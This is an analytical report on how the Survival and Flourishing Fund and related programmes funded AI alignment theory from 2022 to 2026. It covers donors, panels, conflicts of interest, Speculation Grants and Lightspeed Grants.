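Moskovitz supplied 77% of the core groups' money. These groups received about 7% of everything he gave in the round and under 2% of what Tallinn gave. Tallinn's support for core theory fell from $2.1 million in 2025 to $614,000. Of that, $418,000 was for Topos and is probably conditional, because it carries the mark SFF used for matching pledges the year before.

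In 2026, both donors funded five core groups that Tallinn alone had supported in 2025: Eisenstat, Payor, AFFINE, Topos and the Metaphysics Institute. Tallinn's money for them fell from $1.34 million to $579,000, while Moskovitz added $1.1 million, so Moskovitz's money seems to have partly replaced Tallinn's. The drop does not show that Tallinn had lost interest in theory. If the software allocated Moskovitz's money first, or if the two donors agreed to divide the grantees, there would have been little left for Tallinn to fund for Eisenstat or Payor. SFF has not said how it combined their budgets. Dovetail's grant of exactly $1 million suggests that someone chose the figure by hand, since the process allocates money $1,000 at a time and rarely produces such a round number.

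Mixed groups got most of their money from Tallinn. ACS became the largest recipient on the theoretical side, with $1.58 million. It had received $12,000 through the S-Process in the second half of 2023 and $64,000 in 2024.

### Who dropped out and who came back

Topos is the only theory group that received something in all six rounds, but the amounts varied too much for an institute with salaried staff to plan around. Its recommendation fell by 99% between late 2022 and late 2023, then returned to its old level in 2026. In the worst round, the panel recommended only $4,000, though Topos also received a Speculation Grant of $70,000.

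PIBBSS received grants in both halves of 2023, nothing in 2024, and $1.01 million in 2025. After the Lightspeed grant in 2023, Payor also received nothing in 2024 but was funded again in 2025. Simplex received $74,000 in 2024, nothing in 2025, and $647,000 in 2026. ALTER received $82,000 in 2025, a fifth of what SFF had recommended for it in early 2022, and again received nothing in 2026.

Orthogonal has received nothing from SFF since 2023, and ARC nothing since 2024. Wentworth, Lorell and CORAL received a combined $628,000 in 2025 but do not appear in the 2026 results. Live Theory is not listed under that name either, but Groundless Alignment, which has the same fiscal sponsor and seems to continue its work, received $16,000.

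SFF does not publish the names of applicants it turned down. A group may be missing from the results because the panel saw no value in it, because it failed to win a Speculation Grant and so never reached the panel, or because it had enough money and did not apply. A group's absence therefore doesn't show whether SFF was a dependable donor. Continuous support was rare, however. Of the nine core groups in the 2025 results, only three (Topos, Eisenstat and the Metaphysics Institute) also appeared in both 2024 and 2026.

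### Next to evaluations, policy and infrastructure

A few large organisations each received more than the core theory groups combined, which received $6.1 million over the six rounds. METR received $6.2 million, including $3.247 million for its predecessor at ARC. Lightcone Infrastructure received about $8.6 million, though some of that indirectly supports theorists, who publish on its forum, LessWrong.

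Comparisons within single rounds are similar:

- In the first half of 2023, FAR AI received two grants worth $3.09 million, 45 times the amount for Topos.
- In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and its political arm received $2.77 million, nearly five times the core total. Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, received $586,000, slightly more than the four core groups together.
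- In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, received $2.04 million, about as much as all ten core grants. The AI Policy Institute received $1.64 million.
- In 2026 Lightcone received $3.68 million, Oath Technologies $2.98 million and Atlas Computing $2.78 million. Each of the three received more than the core groups together.

Core theorists received a larger share of the grants than of the dollars in 2025. They had ten of the 88 grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed that year, about one in nine, but their average grant was $210,000, against $390,000 for the round as a whole. One or two people with a fiscal sponsor need less money than an organisation with thirty employees, so a low share of the dollars is not by itself evidence that the evaluators thought poorly of theory.

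The Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how it would have distributed an extra $15 million in its 2025 round. Topos would have received $260,000, and the Metaphysics Institute and Payor $40,000 each. The list names most recipients only by their sponsoring charity, but even counting two further grants that may belong to core theorists, the group would have received about $400,000, or under 3% of the extra money, compared with 6% of the actual round.

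More money in 2025 would therefore have done little for core theory. The true figure may be somewhat higher than the list shows, because SFF left out additions that were below both $100,000 and 10% of the applicant's request.

### How much the sorting matters

The share depends heavily on which groups count as theory, and the effect differs by round. The next table compares four definitions. The narrow definition removes Topos, the Metaphysics Institute and Payor from the core because their work's link to agent foundations is the most debatable. The widest adds MIRI and three grantees whose work SFF's tables do not describe.

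| Definition | 2022-H2 | 2023-H1 | 2023-H2 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow core | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Core | 6.5% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| Core and mixed | 28.3% | 2.5% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Core, mixed, MIRI and undescribed grantees | 28.3% | 2.5% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 19.5% | 10.8% |

On the narrow definition, SFF's own process gave agent foundations nothing for three rounds in a row, and the little that theorists received in that period came through Lightspeed. On all four definitions, 2025 was a better year than 2023, 2024 or 2026. Whether it was also better than late 2022 depends on how ARC's grant is treated.

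MIRI received $54,000 in 2024, $1.607 million in 2025, and nothing in 2026. The 2025 amount was more than six times what any core group except Eisenstat received that year. Counting MIRI as theory would raise the combined share for 2025 to about 17%, but it had turned to policy by then.

The undescribed grantees are Medronho ($564,000 in 2025), Missing Measures ($338,000 in 2025 and $276,000 in 2026) and GD Research ($100,000 in 2026). SFF describes each grant only as general support of the named project. The grantees' fiscal sponsors don't show whether they do theory either. Lightcone Infrastructure, which sponsors Missing Measures and GD Research, has sponsored Wentworth and Lorell but also AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI companies. Ashgro, which sponsors Medronho, has sponsored CORAL and the training programme AI Safety Camp. If Medronho and Missing Measures were both core theory groups,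 the core share in 2025 would rise from 6.1% to 8.7%, and Medronho would be the second-largest core recipient that year. It is safer to leave all three out until someone identifies them.

SFF also funded other kinds of conceptual work. In the first half of 2023, it recommended $1.327 million for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which uses game theory to study how conflict involving advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale. BERI received $631,000 in the same round for its collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which does some theoretical research. Neither group is counted here because neither mainly studies what agents are. Including both in full would raise the combined share of that round from 2.5% to almost 12%. Funding for agent foundations and closely related work collapsed in early 2023, but other conceptual work did fairly well.

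SFF has also funded arguments that alignment is impossible. It recommended $170,000 for a project called Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs in late 2022 and $135,000 for one called AGI Inherent Non-Safety in 2024. The $274,000 that Roman Yampolskiy's laboratory at the University of Louisville received in 2023 could also be counted, since Yampolskiy argues that people may never be able to control advanced AI, but that grant was for the laboratory in general. The three grants total $579,000, under 0.4% of the six rounds. This work is theoretical, but it makes little sense to add these grants to those for the core groups, because the core groups' research cannot succeed if its conclusions are right.

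Sorting grants by cause area shows little about how much went to theory. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, assigns 86% of the 2025 round to AI and 7%, about $2.5 million, to biosecurity. The rest went to areas including fertility, longevity, forecasting and "math research". Some theory may be counted as "math research", but not much, because the rest totals only about $2.4 million, and the forecasting platform Metaculus and the fertility company Ovelle Bio together received $1.4 million of the round. Most of the $2.1 million for core theory must therefore be in the AI category, where it makes up at most 7% of the money.

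## Who evaluated the applications and how they judged theory

In 2024 a panel of three people directed only 17% of the SFF round but accounted for 68% of the money recommended for core theory groups. In 2025 Recommenders on the larger Main Track also supported these groups, and core theory received its largest share since 2022. Because the panel changes each round, theorists' income has depended on who served and what they thought of research that may take decades.

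### The people on the panels

Six Recommenders evaluated applications in the late 2022 round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named three of them: Nick Hay, an AI researcher; Alyssa Vance, a long-time contributor to LessWrong; and Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked on agent foundations at MIRI. For the first half of 2023, it named Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician; Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist known for arguing that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves whatever their goals; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at OpenAI who expected very powerful AI within years.

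Several of these evaluators could follow the mathematics, but agent foundations still got little money. Garrabrant's panel recommended large grants for ARC and the Topos Institute but nothing for agent foundations in the narrow sense, and the early 2023 panel recommended $69,000 for core theory. Perhaps few theorists applied. MIRI still supported some of them, including Vanessa Kosoy. Her group, CORAL, had to find its own money after MIRI changed course, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025).

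Since 2024 each main round has had twelve Recommenders in three tracks.

| Track | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main (six people) | Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd, Deger Turan, three anonymous | Malo Bourgon, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Nate Soares, two anonymous |
| Freedom (three) | Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson, one anonymous | Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson, one anonymous |
| Fairness (three) | Irene Solaiman, two anonymous | Bálint Gyevnár, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Irene Solaiman |

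Alexander writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and Turan runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. Bourgon is MIRI's chief executive, and Soares is its president. Labenz hosts a podcast about AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh studies AI risk at Cambridge.

None of the people SFF named on the Main Track served in both years, but two of the three Freedom Recommenders did. This gave theorists some continuity, because most of their support in 2024 came from the Freedom Track. SFF planned the same panel sizes for 2026 and warned past grantees that different people would probably read their next application. Mowshowitz served again in 2026.

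Half the panel chose to stay anonymous in late 2022 and in 2024, and a quarter did in 2025. Mowshowitz thinks Tallinn set up SFF largely so that he could honestly tell people his donations were out of his hands, and would not have to wonder whether everyone he met was trying to raise money. Recommenders now face the same problem, which is probably why many of them prefer not to be named. Because of this anonymity, outsiders can trace money to a track but hardly ever to a particular recommender.

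### Which tracks paid for theory

In 2024 and 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published each track's contribution to every grant, in thousands of dollars.

| Year and group | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: Topos Institute | – | 213 | – | – |
| 2024: Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 142 | 16 | – | 38 |
| 2024: Eisenstat Research Program | – | 103 | – | – |
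| 2024: Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | – | 53 | – | – |
| **2024: core share of the track's money** | 1.2% | 11.7% | 0% | 2.2% |
| 2025: Eisenstat Research Program | 251 | 195 | – | 147 |
| 2025: John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | – | 30 |
| 2025: AFFINE (two grants) | 43 | 161 | – | 40 |
| 2025: David Lorell | 80 | 110 | – | 40 |
| 2025: Topos Institute | 7 | 211 | – | 2 |
| 2025: James Payor | 105 | 34 | – | 63 |
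| 2025: CORAL | 47 | 71 | – | 22 |
| 2025: Live Theory | 69 | 59 | – | – |
| 2025: Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | 85 | – | – | – |
| **2025: core share of the track's money** | 5.3% | 6.9% | 0% | 9.6% |

In 2024, support for core theory seems to have come from one or two champions. Three of the four groups got all their money from the Freedom Track, as did MIRI, which received $54,000. Of the four, only ARC had support from the Main Track. Simplex, by contrast, had broad but mild approval. The Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated member that follows the panel's average, supplied $69,000 of its $74,000. Timaeus also had a champion, but a different one, since its whole $343,000 came from the Main Track.

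The Freedom Track's support for theory reflected who its Recommenders were rather than its theme. SFF asks them to look for ways to prevent concentrations of authority and to use AI to strengthen human freedom, and a theorem about self-trust does neither in any obvious way. But Recommenders on any track can fund any eligible application, and SFF observed that in 2025 they crossed track boundaries so often that the tracks had become less meaningful.

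Support was wider in 2025. Eight of the ten core grants drew on both the Main and the Freedom Track, and eight drew on the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which made Eisenstat its fifth-largest recipient. Two enthusiastic Recommenders would have trouble producing that result alone, because their valuations are averaged with everyone else's. If two Recommenders out of twelve value a project at 10 and the rest value it at zero, its average is 1.7, which is lower than that of a project all twelve value at 3.

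Even so, only a few evaluators may have supported theory. If Tallinn split the Main Track's $14.97 million equally among its six members, each directed about $2.5 million, and one member could have supplied the track's entire $795,000 for theory by spending a third of that share. The year before, the track had given core theory only $142,000, all of it for ARC. The increase came when two MIRI leaders, Soares and Bourgon, joined. They would have known much of this research well, though any of the six members could have caused the increase.

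By the same arithmetic, more than one member of the Freedom Track probably supported theory and neighbouring work. PIBBSS, ACS and MIRI received $3.25 million from the track in 2025, which was 98% of what SFF recommended for the three of them. With the core groups, the total is $4.2 million, about 90% of what each of the track's three members would have directed under an equal split. Mowshowitz is unlikely to have spent 90% of his budget this way, because he writes that he values work on government and company policy most highly. He also says that he gave low priority to training and talent development, which is a large part of what PIBBSS does. This inference would fail if Tallinn gave Mowshowitz far more than a third of the money.

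The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave PIBBSS, ACS and MIRI nothing, but this doesn't show that the other nine Recommenders saw no value in them. SFF's software compares the value of each applicant's next dollar, and after PIBBSS received a million dollars from the Freedom Track, every Recommender valued its next dollar less. All three had also accepted matching pledges, which raise an applicant's scores in the software. Still, without the Freedom Track, the three would have received only $75,000 under the panel's actual allocations, and probably not several times more.

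### Recommenders with ties to the applicants

Soares and Bourgon evaluated applications in a round that recommended $1.607 million for MIRI, which they run. The 2025 announcement includes no rule for evaluators whose own organisations apply. It lists $1.561 million of MIRI's money under the Freedom Track and only $46,000 under the Main Track, where both men were evaluators. The four other evaluators on the Main Track could have recommended that $46,000. This split is what one would expect if the two men had left MIRI's application to others, whether SFF required it or they chose to.

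Mowshowitz seems to have done something similar. He sat on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, which used to house Lightcone Infrastructure, and he says this gives him a conflict of interest. He calls Lightcone his top pick across all categories, yet the Freedom Track gave it only $26,000 of its $1.311 million in 2025 and $28,000 of its $513,500 in 2024. Those grants should have been much larger if he had been free to fund his favourite.

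Applicants could still receive funding when their leader was on the panel, even from that leader's own track. In 2024 Balsa, the policy nonprofit that Mowshowitz founded, received $33,000, all from the three-person Freedom Track. The same track supplied all $38,000 for Psychosecurity Ethics, a project on manipulation by AI. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) names the project's leader as "Neil Watson", apparently his fellow Recommender Nell Watson, and says he was excited to help fund it. A colleague may have supplied each grant in full while the interested person abstained, but SFF's tables report funding only by track, so readers can't check this.

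The Eisenstat Research Program is the most important case for theory. MIRI was one of the two charities receiving its grant, and Mowshowitz describes it as two people doing research at MIRI. The Main Track gave it $251,000 in 2025, more than it gave any other core group, after giving it nothing in 2024. If Soares and Bourgon abstained only on MIRI's own application, their evaluations could have directed some of that money. This need not be improper. They were among the few people on any panel who could judge Sam Eisenstat's mathematics directly, and a rule excluding everyone with a connection would leave theory to be judged by people who had never read it.

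The same overlap existed in earlier rounds. While Garrabrant was on the panel in late 2022, MIRI was the receiving charity for a $546,000 grant to AI Impacts. After serving as a Recommender, Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, for which SFF recommended $505,000 in 2024 and $2.035 million in 2025. He was an applicant by then and no longer a named evaluator, so there was no formal conflict, but evaluators and applicants are largely the same group of people.

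### What Tallinn asked for

Neither Tallinn nor SFF has asked for theory as a category of its own. The priorities Tallinn published in 2023 were mostly regulatory, such as certifying data centres and making AI developers liable for harm. In 2024 SFF added tracks for freedom and fairness. For 2026 it announced separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. SFF invites philosophical research in the self-enhancement round, but on how people should use enhancement technologies.

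Those three rounds have their own Recommenders, whom SFF promised to choose for their expertise in the subject. SFF can therefore have specialists evaluate a field that generalists would struggle to judge, but it has not done so for alignment theory. Theorists compete in the Main Round with biosecurity labs and lobbying groups, and are judged by whichever Recommenders SFF has invited.

Tallinn's priorities can affect an application before any Recommender sees it. Applicants normally need a Speculation Grant to enter the round, and SFF asks the people who approve these grants to weigh Tallinn's priorities along with SFF's mission and their personal judgment. A Recommender can add an application that has no Speculation Grant, but SFF says this is rare.

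Tallinn helped theorists most by letting the Freedom Track direct nearly $14 million in 2025, when SFF had forecast up to $4 million. That decision probably had nothing to do with theory, and most of the extra money went to policy groups, such as RAND's technology and security centre. But core theorists got 7% of the track's grants, or $961,000. The same share of $4 million would have been about $275,000, which would have cut their total for the year by roughly a third. This is a rough estimate, since a Recommender with less to spend might have protected theory and cut something else.

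### Mowshowitz's reasons

Most of what is public about Recommenders' reasoning on theory comes from Mowshowitz, whose two guides to nonprofits draw on what he learned in the 2024 and 2025 rounds. He wrote the guides for outside donors, so his ratings are not a record of how he scored anyone at SFF, but they agree fairly well with his track's decisions.

He rates each group on how confident he is that it is at least a good choice and on how much more money it could use. For the money rating, "low" means under about $250,000, "medium" means up to about $2 million, and "high" means anything above that. The last column shows the Freedom Track's part of each group's 2025 recommendation, in thousands of dollars.

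| Group | Confidence | Room for more money | From the Freedom Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topos Institute | High | High | 211 of 220 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | High | Medium | 195 of 593 |
| CORAL | High | Medium | 71 of 140 |
| AFFINE (algorithm design) | Medium | Low | 64 of 79 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | Low | Low | 0 of 85 |
| Orthogonal | High | Medium | no grant |
| ARC | High | Medium | no grant |
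| ACS | High | Medium | 689 of 706 |
| Timaeus | High | High | 195 of 276 |
| MIRI | High | High | 1,561 of 1,607 |

He has "high confidence" that these are capable people making a serious attempt and, for Topos, that donations will produce mathematical research. This does not mean that he expects success. He thinks Topos's work "all likely amounts to nothing", but that the possible gain is large and the possible harm very small. He calls Orthogonal a long shot and admits that the people he consults about it have become less enthusiastic. He thinks CORAL deserves to continue, even though it has made less progress than one might hope.

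He could rarely check the mathematics himself. He writes that he would like the time to study CORAL's theoretical questions but has decided he can't spare it. For Timaeus he relied partly on praise from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and from Wentworth and Kosoy. Both Wentworth and Kosoy's group received SFF money in 2025. Asking one theorist about another is sensible, and probably the only practical method, but it favours people established theorists already know.

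Mowshowitz listed the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, with low confidence, because people he trusts strongly endorsed it, though he also saw "plenty of signs that the whole thing is rather bonkers". Its founder, Alex Zhu, wants to find a mathematical basis for ethics, drawing on decision theory and Eastern philosophy, and plans to spend more than eight years on it. The Freedom Track funded the institute in 2024 but not in 2025, when somebody on the Main Track supported it instead.

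He makes two general arguments for theory. He thinks the first AI systems with general human-level ability will probably, but not certainly, be language models, and that people would have better odds with a design whose workings they could derive mathematically. Agent foundations is one route to such a design. Even if that fails, he expects decision theory and game theory to help people navigate the period when AI becomes very powerful. He considers these problems worth trying because few people work on them, though he expects that progress will typically be too small to matter.

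But he also worries that people are "doing decision theory into the void", writing papers that nobody reads and that change nobody's actions. This worry influenced his view of Focal, Vincent Conitzer's research group at Carnegie Mellon, which studies how AI agents could cooperate. He gave the group low confidence because he doubted that it was heading anywhere interesting enough, though he said he was not at all sure of this.

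The guide has no 2026 edition. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Giving Tuesday* on 1 December that he had not found time to update it, so his published verdicts stop before the 2026 round, in which Dovetail won its first SFF grant.

### Slow research and short timelines

Mowshowitz also mentions "the increased urgency of other options", which is the main argument against funding theory. If a line of research needs fifteen years to produce something an AI developer can use, and a Recommender thinks there is a 20% chance that the world has that long before AI becomes dangerously capable, that alone cuts the grant's expected value by four-fifths, apart from any doubt about whether the mathematics will work. To compete with a project that is sure to finish in time, the research has to do five times as much good per dollar if it does finish in time.

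MIRI's leaders took this argument further than most. They concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough, dissolved their agent foundations team and began campaigning for an international agreement to halt AI development. Mowshowitz called the decision a bad sign for the world, but still ranked MIRI among the groups donors should support if they agree with it. In 2025 his track gave MIRI about 60% more than all the core theory groups combined. The two kinds of grant can complement each other, because a successful halt would raise the chance of having fifteen years and so make theory worth more.

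Neglect can make up for the five-fold penalty, because when very few people work on a problem, the next researcher may well do five times as much good as one more person in a crowded field. John Wentworth, himself an SFF grantee, offered an explanation for why theory stays neglected in his 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compared alignment researchers to a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. In his account, people arrive intending to work on the hardest part of the problem, make no progress, and drift to questions that yield results, whether or not the answers would help with a system much smarter than its makers. Donors and employers reinforce this drift by rewarding visible results.

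Mowshowitz advises donors that a small donation is more likely to make a difference to a cause that fits badly into the formulas of large foundations, and he urges people who understand such a cause to fund it. He acted on this in 2024 by giving less priority to research on existing models, partly because other donors could easily see its merits. That may be why Timaeus got nothing from the Freedom Track that year. By 2025 he was recommending Timaeus for large donations.

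Not everyone accepts the diagnosis. Defenders of experimental work can reply that it studies the systems companies are building, and that a theory of idealised agents may never apply to them. Some also expect to use moderately capable AI, once it is trustworthy enough, to do the harder research. The urgent job is then to make the next few generations of models reliable, and AI could overtake a human theorist's decade of work in months. This plan weakens Wentworth's argument only if people can tell good alignment research from bad when an AI produces it. That is a lot to assume when the research proposes a definition, because no test can settle whether a definition is right.

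AI systems that prove theorems complicate the fifteen-year estimate. They can shorten the time between a precise conjecture and its proof, but much of agent foundations consists of finding out what to conjecture, and a faster prover does not show whether a definition of "goal" fits the things people worry about. These systems are also evidence that very capable AI is close, which leaves less time for the rest of the work. It is hard to say which effect is larger. A theorist who already has a well-posed problem should gain, but one still looking for concepts, like Zhu, may gain very little.

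### What more money would have bought

Core theorists gained little when the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated a larger 2025 budget. They would have received about 2% of the first extra $5 million, most of it for Topos. The panel would have given $1.36 million, more than a quarter of the money, to the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the charity behind the grant platform Manifund.

The next $10 million would have been slightly better for core theory, which would have received about $300,000. Topos would again have received most of it, $190,000, and $40,000 would probably have gone to Wentworth. Eisenstat, CORAL and Lorell do not appear at either level, so any increase for them was too small for SFF to list. Among the mixed groups, PIBBSS is also missing, while ALTER would have received $260,000 on top of the $82,000 it got in the actual round.

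So the panel did not have a list of other theorists it would have funded next. Its members apparently thought that Eisenstat's $593,000 and Lorell's $230,000 were about as much as those projects could use well. They may still have thought highly of both projects. Mowshowitz noted at the time that Eisenstat had enough money for now but that it would not last long, and a funding curve drawn for a single round takes little account of the following year.

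Mowshowitz thinks there is a more general fault in judging grants by the value of the next dollar, as this process does. It rewards organisations that leave their most important work unfunded, because that is where a dollar seems to do the most good, and penalises those that secured funding for that work first. He advises donors not to insist on being the "funder of last resort", to pay people partly for what they have already achieved, to spare them from proving themselves again each year, and not to worry much about giving slightly too much. In his experience, applying for grants pushes researchers towards work that is easy to explain to a stranger. A theorist ten years from a result has more to lose from this than most researchers, and would benefit more from a second year's salary than the simulation implies.

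## Speculation Grants, Lightspeed Grants and matching pledges

A main round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a researcher whose salary runs out sooner. Tallinn has therefore also funded applicants through faster routes that depend less on a panel, and theorists have benefited from some of them. Core theory groups received about 12% of the early grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results, twice their share of the money the panel recommended. Matching pledges help theorists less, because a recipient gets the money only if other donors also give.

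### Who makes Speculation Grants

About 40 people, whom SFF calls Speculators, can each approve a grant at any time of year without consulting a panel. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, they had about $20 million to allocate in February 2025, up from an initial $4 million, and a typical Speculator had a budget of $400,000. Speculators never handle the money, which comes from Tallinn's donations. Their budgets are entries in SFF's spreadsheet that limit how much each person may recommend. A decision can come within a week. The Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warns that these grants reflect one person's judgment and may not fit the Fund's long-term vision.

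Eighteen Speculators have let SFF publish their names. At least five have worked at MIRI: its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Andrew Critch, and the former researchers Jessica Taylor and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. A theorist has to persuade only one Speculator, and these five can all follow the arguments. No main-round panel has had that many named members from agent foundations.

### How a Speculator's budget grows or shrinks

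SFF replenishes each Speculator's budget according to how highly the next panel values their grants. In its example, a Speculator called Alice starts with $200,000 and gives $50,000 to the fictional Beta Institute. SFF then records an "impact future", a promise to adjust her remaining $150,000 budget once the panel has evaluated the institute.

After the round, SFF measures the value of her grant in "first dollars". The most valuable dollar that Tallinn granted in the round counts as 1, and every other dollar counts as 1 or less. Tallinn also chooses a total amount for replenishing all the Speculators, and SFF divides it in proportion to the value of their grants:

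new budget = remaining budget + value of the grant × (total for replenishment ÷ value of all Speculation Grants)

In the example, the panel thinks Alice's $50,000 was worth $33,000 in first dollars, and Tallinn's total is three times the value of all the grants. Alice therefore gets back $99,000, which raises her budget to $249,000. The programme grows when Tallinn's total is more than the Speculators spent, and shrinks when it is less.

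With the same multiplier of three, Alice breaks even if the panel thinks her dollars were worth a third as much as the best dollar in the round. If she gave her whole $200,000 to a theory group and the panel valued it at a fifth of the best dollar, she would get back $120,000 and lose $80,000 of her budget. She may still make the grant, since SFF lets Speculators back projects they expect the panel to undervalue, but she could not keep doing so for many years. SFF also settles her budget within a round or so, long before anyone can tell whether a theory was useful, so it rewards Speculators for predicting the panel's opinion.

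Another rule probably disadvantages theorists more than most applicants. If a Speculator also serves as a Recommender, SFF removes that person's scores when it evaluates early grants they made. This sensibly guards against people rewarding themselves, but five of the nine named Recommenders in 2025, including Soares and Mowshowitz, were also named Speculators. If a theory group has only one or two strong supporters, the person who made its early grant may be the only panel member who would have rated it highly.

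### The entry ticket

Speculation Grants began as an optional way to get money sooner. For the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited applicants to request one if they applied at least a week before the deadline. By 2025, applicants needed one to be sure that the Recommenders would consider them.

According to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, Recommenders had to review only the applications that had received a Speculation Grant. This rule seems meant to save the panel's time. Speculators had until two weeks after the April deadline to approve a grant. In earlier rounds, over 95% of the applications that panels evaluated had a Speculation Grant.

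A small Speculation Grant can be enough to get an application considered. Seven successful applicants in 2025 had early grants of only $10,000, and the Eisenstat Research Program had $20,000 before the panel recommended $593,000. Six applicants succeeded without an early grant, including AFFINE's algorithm-design project, presumably because a Recommender had added them. A small early grant is therefore weak evidence of a Speculator's opinion of the work, since the Speculator may only have wanted the panel to consider it.

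This arrangement suits theorists already known to one of the 40 Speculators, but it is much harder on a mathematician with no connections in the field, who may never reach the panel. Nobody outside SFF can tell how many theorists have failed at this stage.

### When the early grant was larger than the recommendation

An applicant whose early grant exceeds the round's recommendation never has to return the excess, and SFF does not deduct it from the next round either. Core theory groups have kept about $651,000 beyond what the rounds recommended for them, in thousands of dollars:

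| Round | Group | Early grant | Recommendation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023-H2 | Orthogonal | 275 | 55 | 220 |
| 2023-H2 | Topos Institute | 70 | 4 | 66 |
| 2024 | Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | 260 | 53 | 207 |
| 2025 | Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | 235 | 85 | 150 |
| 2025 | James Payor | 210 | 202 | 8 |

Orthogonal's $55,000 came from Lightspeed Grants, and SFF's own panel recommended nothing for it.

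In the most extreme case, two panels recommended a total of $138,000 for the Metaphysics Institute and Speculators gave it $495,000. The amount it received above its recommendation in 2025 was the largest in the round. Together with Payor's, it made up more than a quarter of the $0.59 million that SFF paid out above its recommendations. SFF's cumulative list shows the larger of the recommendation and the Speculators' grant for 2024 but the smaller for 2025, so adding up the list understates the institute's income by $150,000.

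A large excess shows that at least one Speculator was much keener than the panel, but it is weak evidence that the grant was a mistake. Speculators may know that an applicant is about to run out of money, or may have looked at the work for longer than a Recommender can. The recommendation can also understate what the panel thought. The institute would have received the same amount for any recommendation up to $235,000, so a Recommender who knew about the early grant had little reason to argue for more than $85,000. The excess also doesn't show that SFF as an institution backs this kind of research, since one individual can approve an early grant. The institute got another large early grant after the poor result of 2024, so either its supporter still had a budget or a second Speculator agreed.

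In 2025, the speculators and the panel were much closer on three other theorists. Payor received $210,000 early, and the panel recommended $202,000. John Wentworth had received $200,000 of his $258,000 before the results came out, and David Lorell had received $130,000 of his $230,000. The main benefit for them was speed. SFF tells applicants that most organisations receive a speculation grant within a month of approval, whereas the results of a round can take most of a year.

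Core groups received $925,000, or 12%, of the $7.67 million in early grants that SFF listed for 2025. The list leaves out applicants who received an early grant but no later recommendation, so the true share could be higher or lower.

### Lightspeed Grants

Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightspeed Grants in the summer of 2023, mainly with Tallinn's money. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, wanted a shorter application and a decision within 60 days. Individuals could apply without a sponsoring charity, and the programme found them a fiscal sponsor when they needed one. This removed an obstacle that lone theorists faced under SFF's rules. About 600 people and groups applied, requesting roughly $150 million in total.

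About five evaluators drew curves for the applicants, as in the S-Process, but the software combined them differently. It first calculated what each evaluator would fund alone. Where several had chosen the same project, it split the cost among them and refunded the excess. If four evaluators each wanted to give an organisation $1,000, each got back $750 to spend elsewhere. It repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund. If only one evaluator supported a theorist, that evaluator had to pay for the whole grant, but the others could not stop it.

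The Survival and Flourishing Fund published the amounts with its own results for the second half of 2023. The main grants for theory and neighbouring work were, in thousands of dollars:

| Recipient | Total | First tranche | Second tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 493 | 438 | 55 |
| ALTER | 340 | 317 | 23 |
| "Hebbar Cognition Theory" | 269 | 203 | 66 |
| James Payor | 266 | 210 | 56 |
| ACS | 232 | 186 | 46 |
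| "Jha Agent Foundations Research" | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| **All six** | 1,700 | 1,439 | 261 |

These six made up about 18% of the programme's $9.62 million. Orthogonal, Payor and Jha, the three that clearly belong to the core, received 9%, a larger share than core groups have had in any of SFF's own rounds since 2022. The only public description of Hebbar's project is its title in SFF's table. If the project was also agent foundations, the core groups' share of Lightspeed and the SFF round together rises from 4.6% to about 6%.

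Lightspeed awarded the first tranche itself. The second became a recommendation within SFF's round, where SFF could offset it against other grants to the same applicant. The second tranche was about $3.95 million, or 41% of the total, across the whole programme, but only 15% of these six recipients' total.

It is only partly clear how much of the second tranche the six received. The $275,000 Speculation Grant replaced Orthogonal's second tranche. SFF's cumulative list includes $23,000 for ALTER, exactly its second tranche, and $58,000 for ACS, which is its second tranche plus the $12,000 that SFF's own panel recommended. SFF seems to have taken over these payments, though the list records recommendations, not transfers. Payor, Hebbar and Jha are not on the list, and SFF's tables don't show whether they received the remaining $137,000.

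The fast option worked less well. Applicants could ask for a "venture grant", paid from Speculators' existing budgets, and expect an answer within 14 days. On 29 July 2023, over three weeks after applications closed, more than 200 of these applicants were told by email that the time for venture grants was over and that any money would now come from the full round. The email was quoted by Nnadi, who had applied for a wastewater-monitoring project in Nigeria.

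### The Initiative Committee

Theorists cannot apply to SFF's Initiative Committee, which chooses its own grantees. SFF's *Initiative Committee* lists the members as Tallinn, the advisers Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters at a time, who approve or reject each proposal. The committee accepts suggestions by email but does not normally reply.

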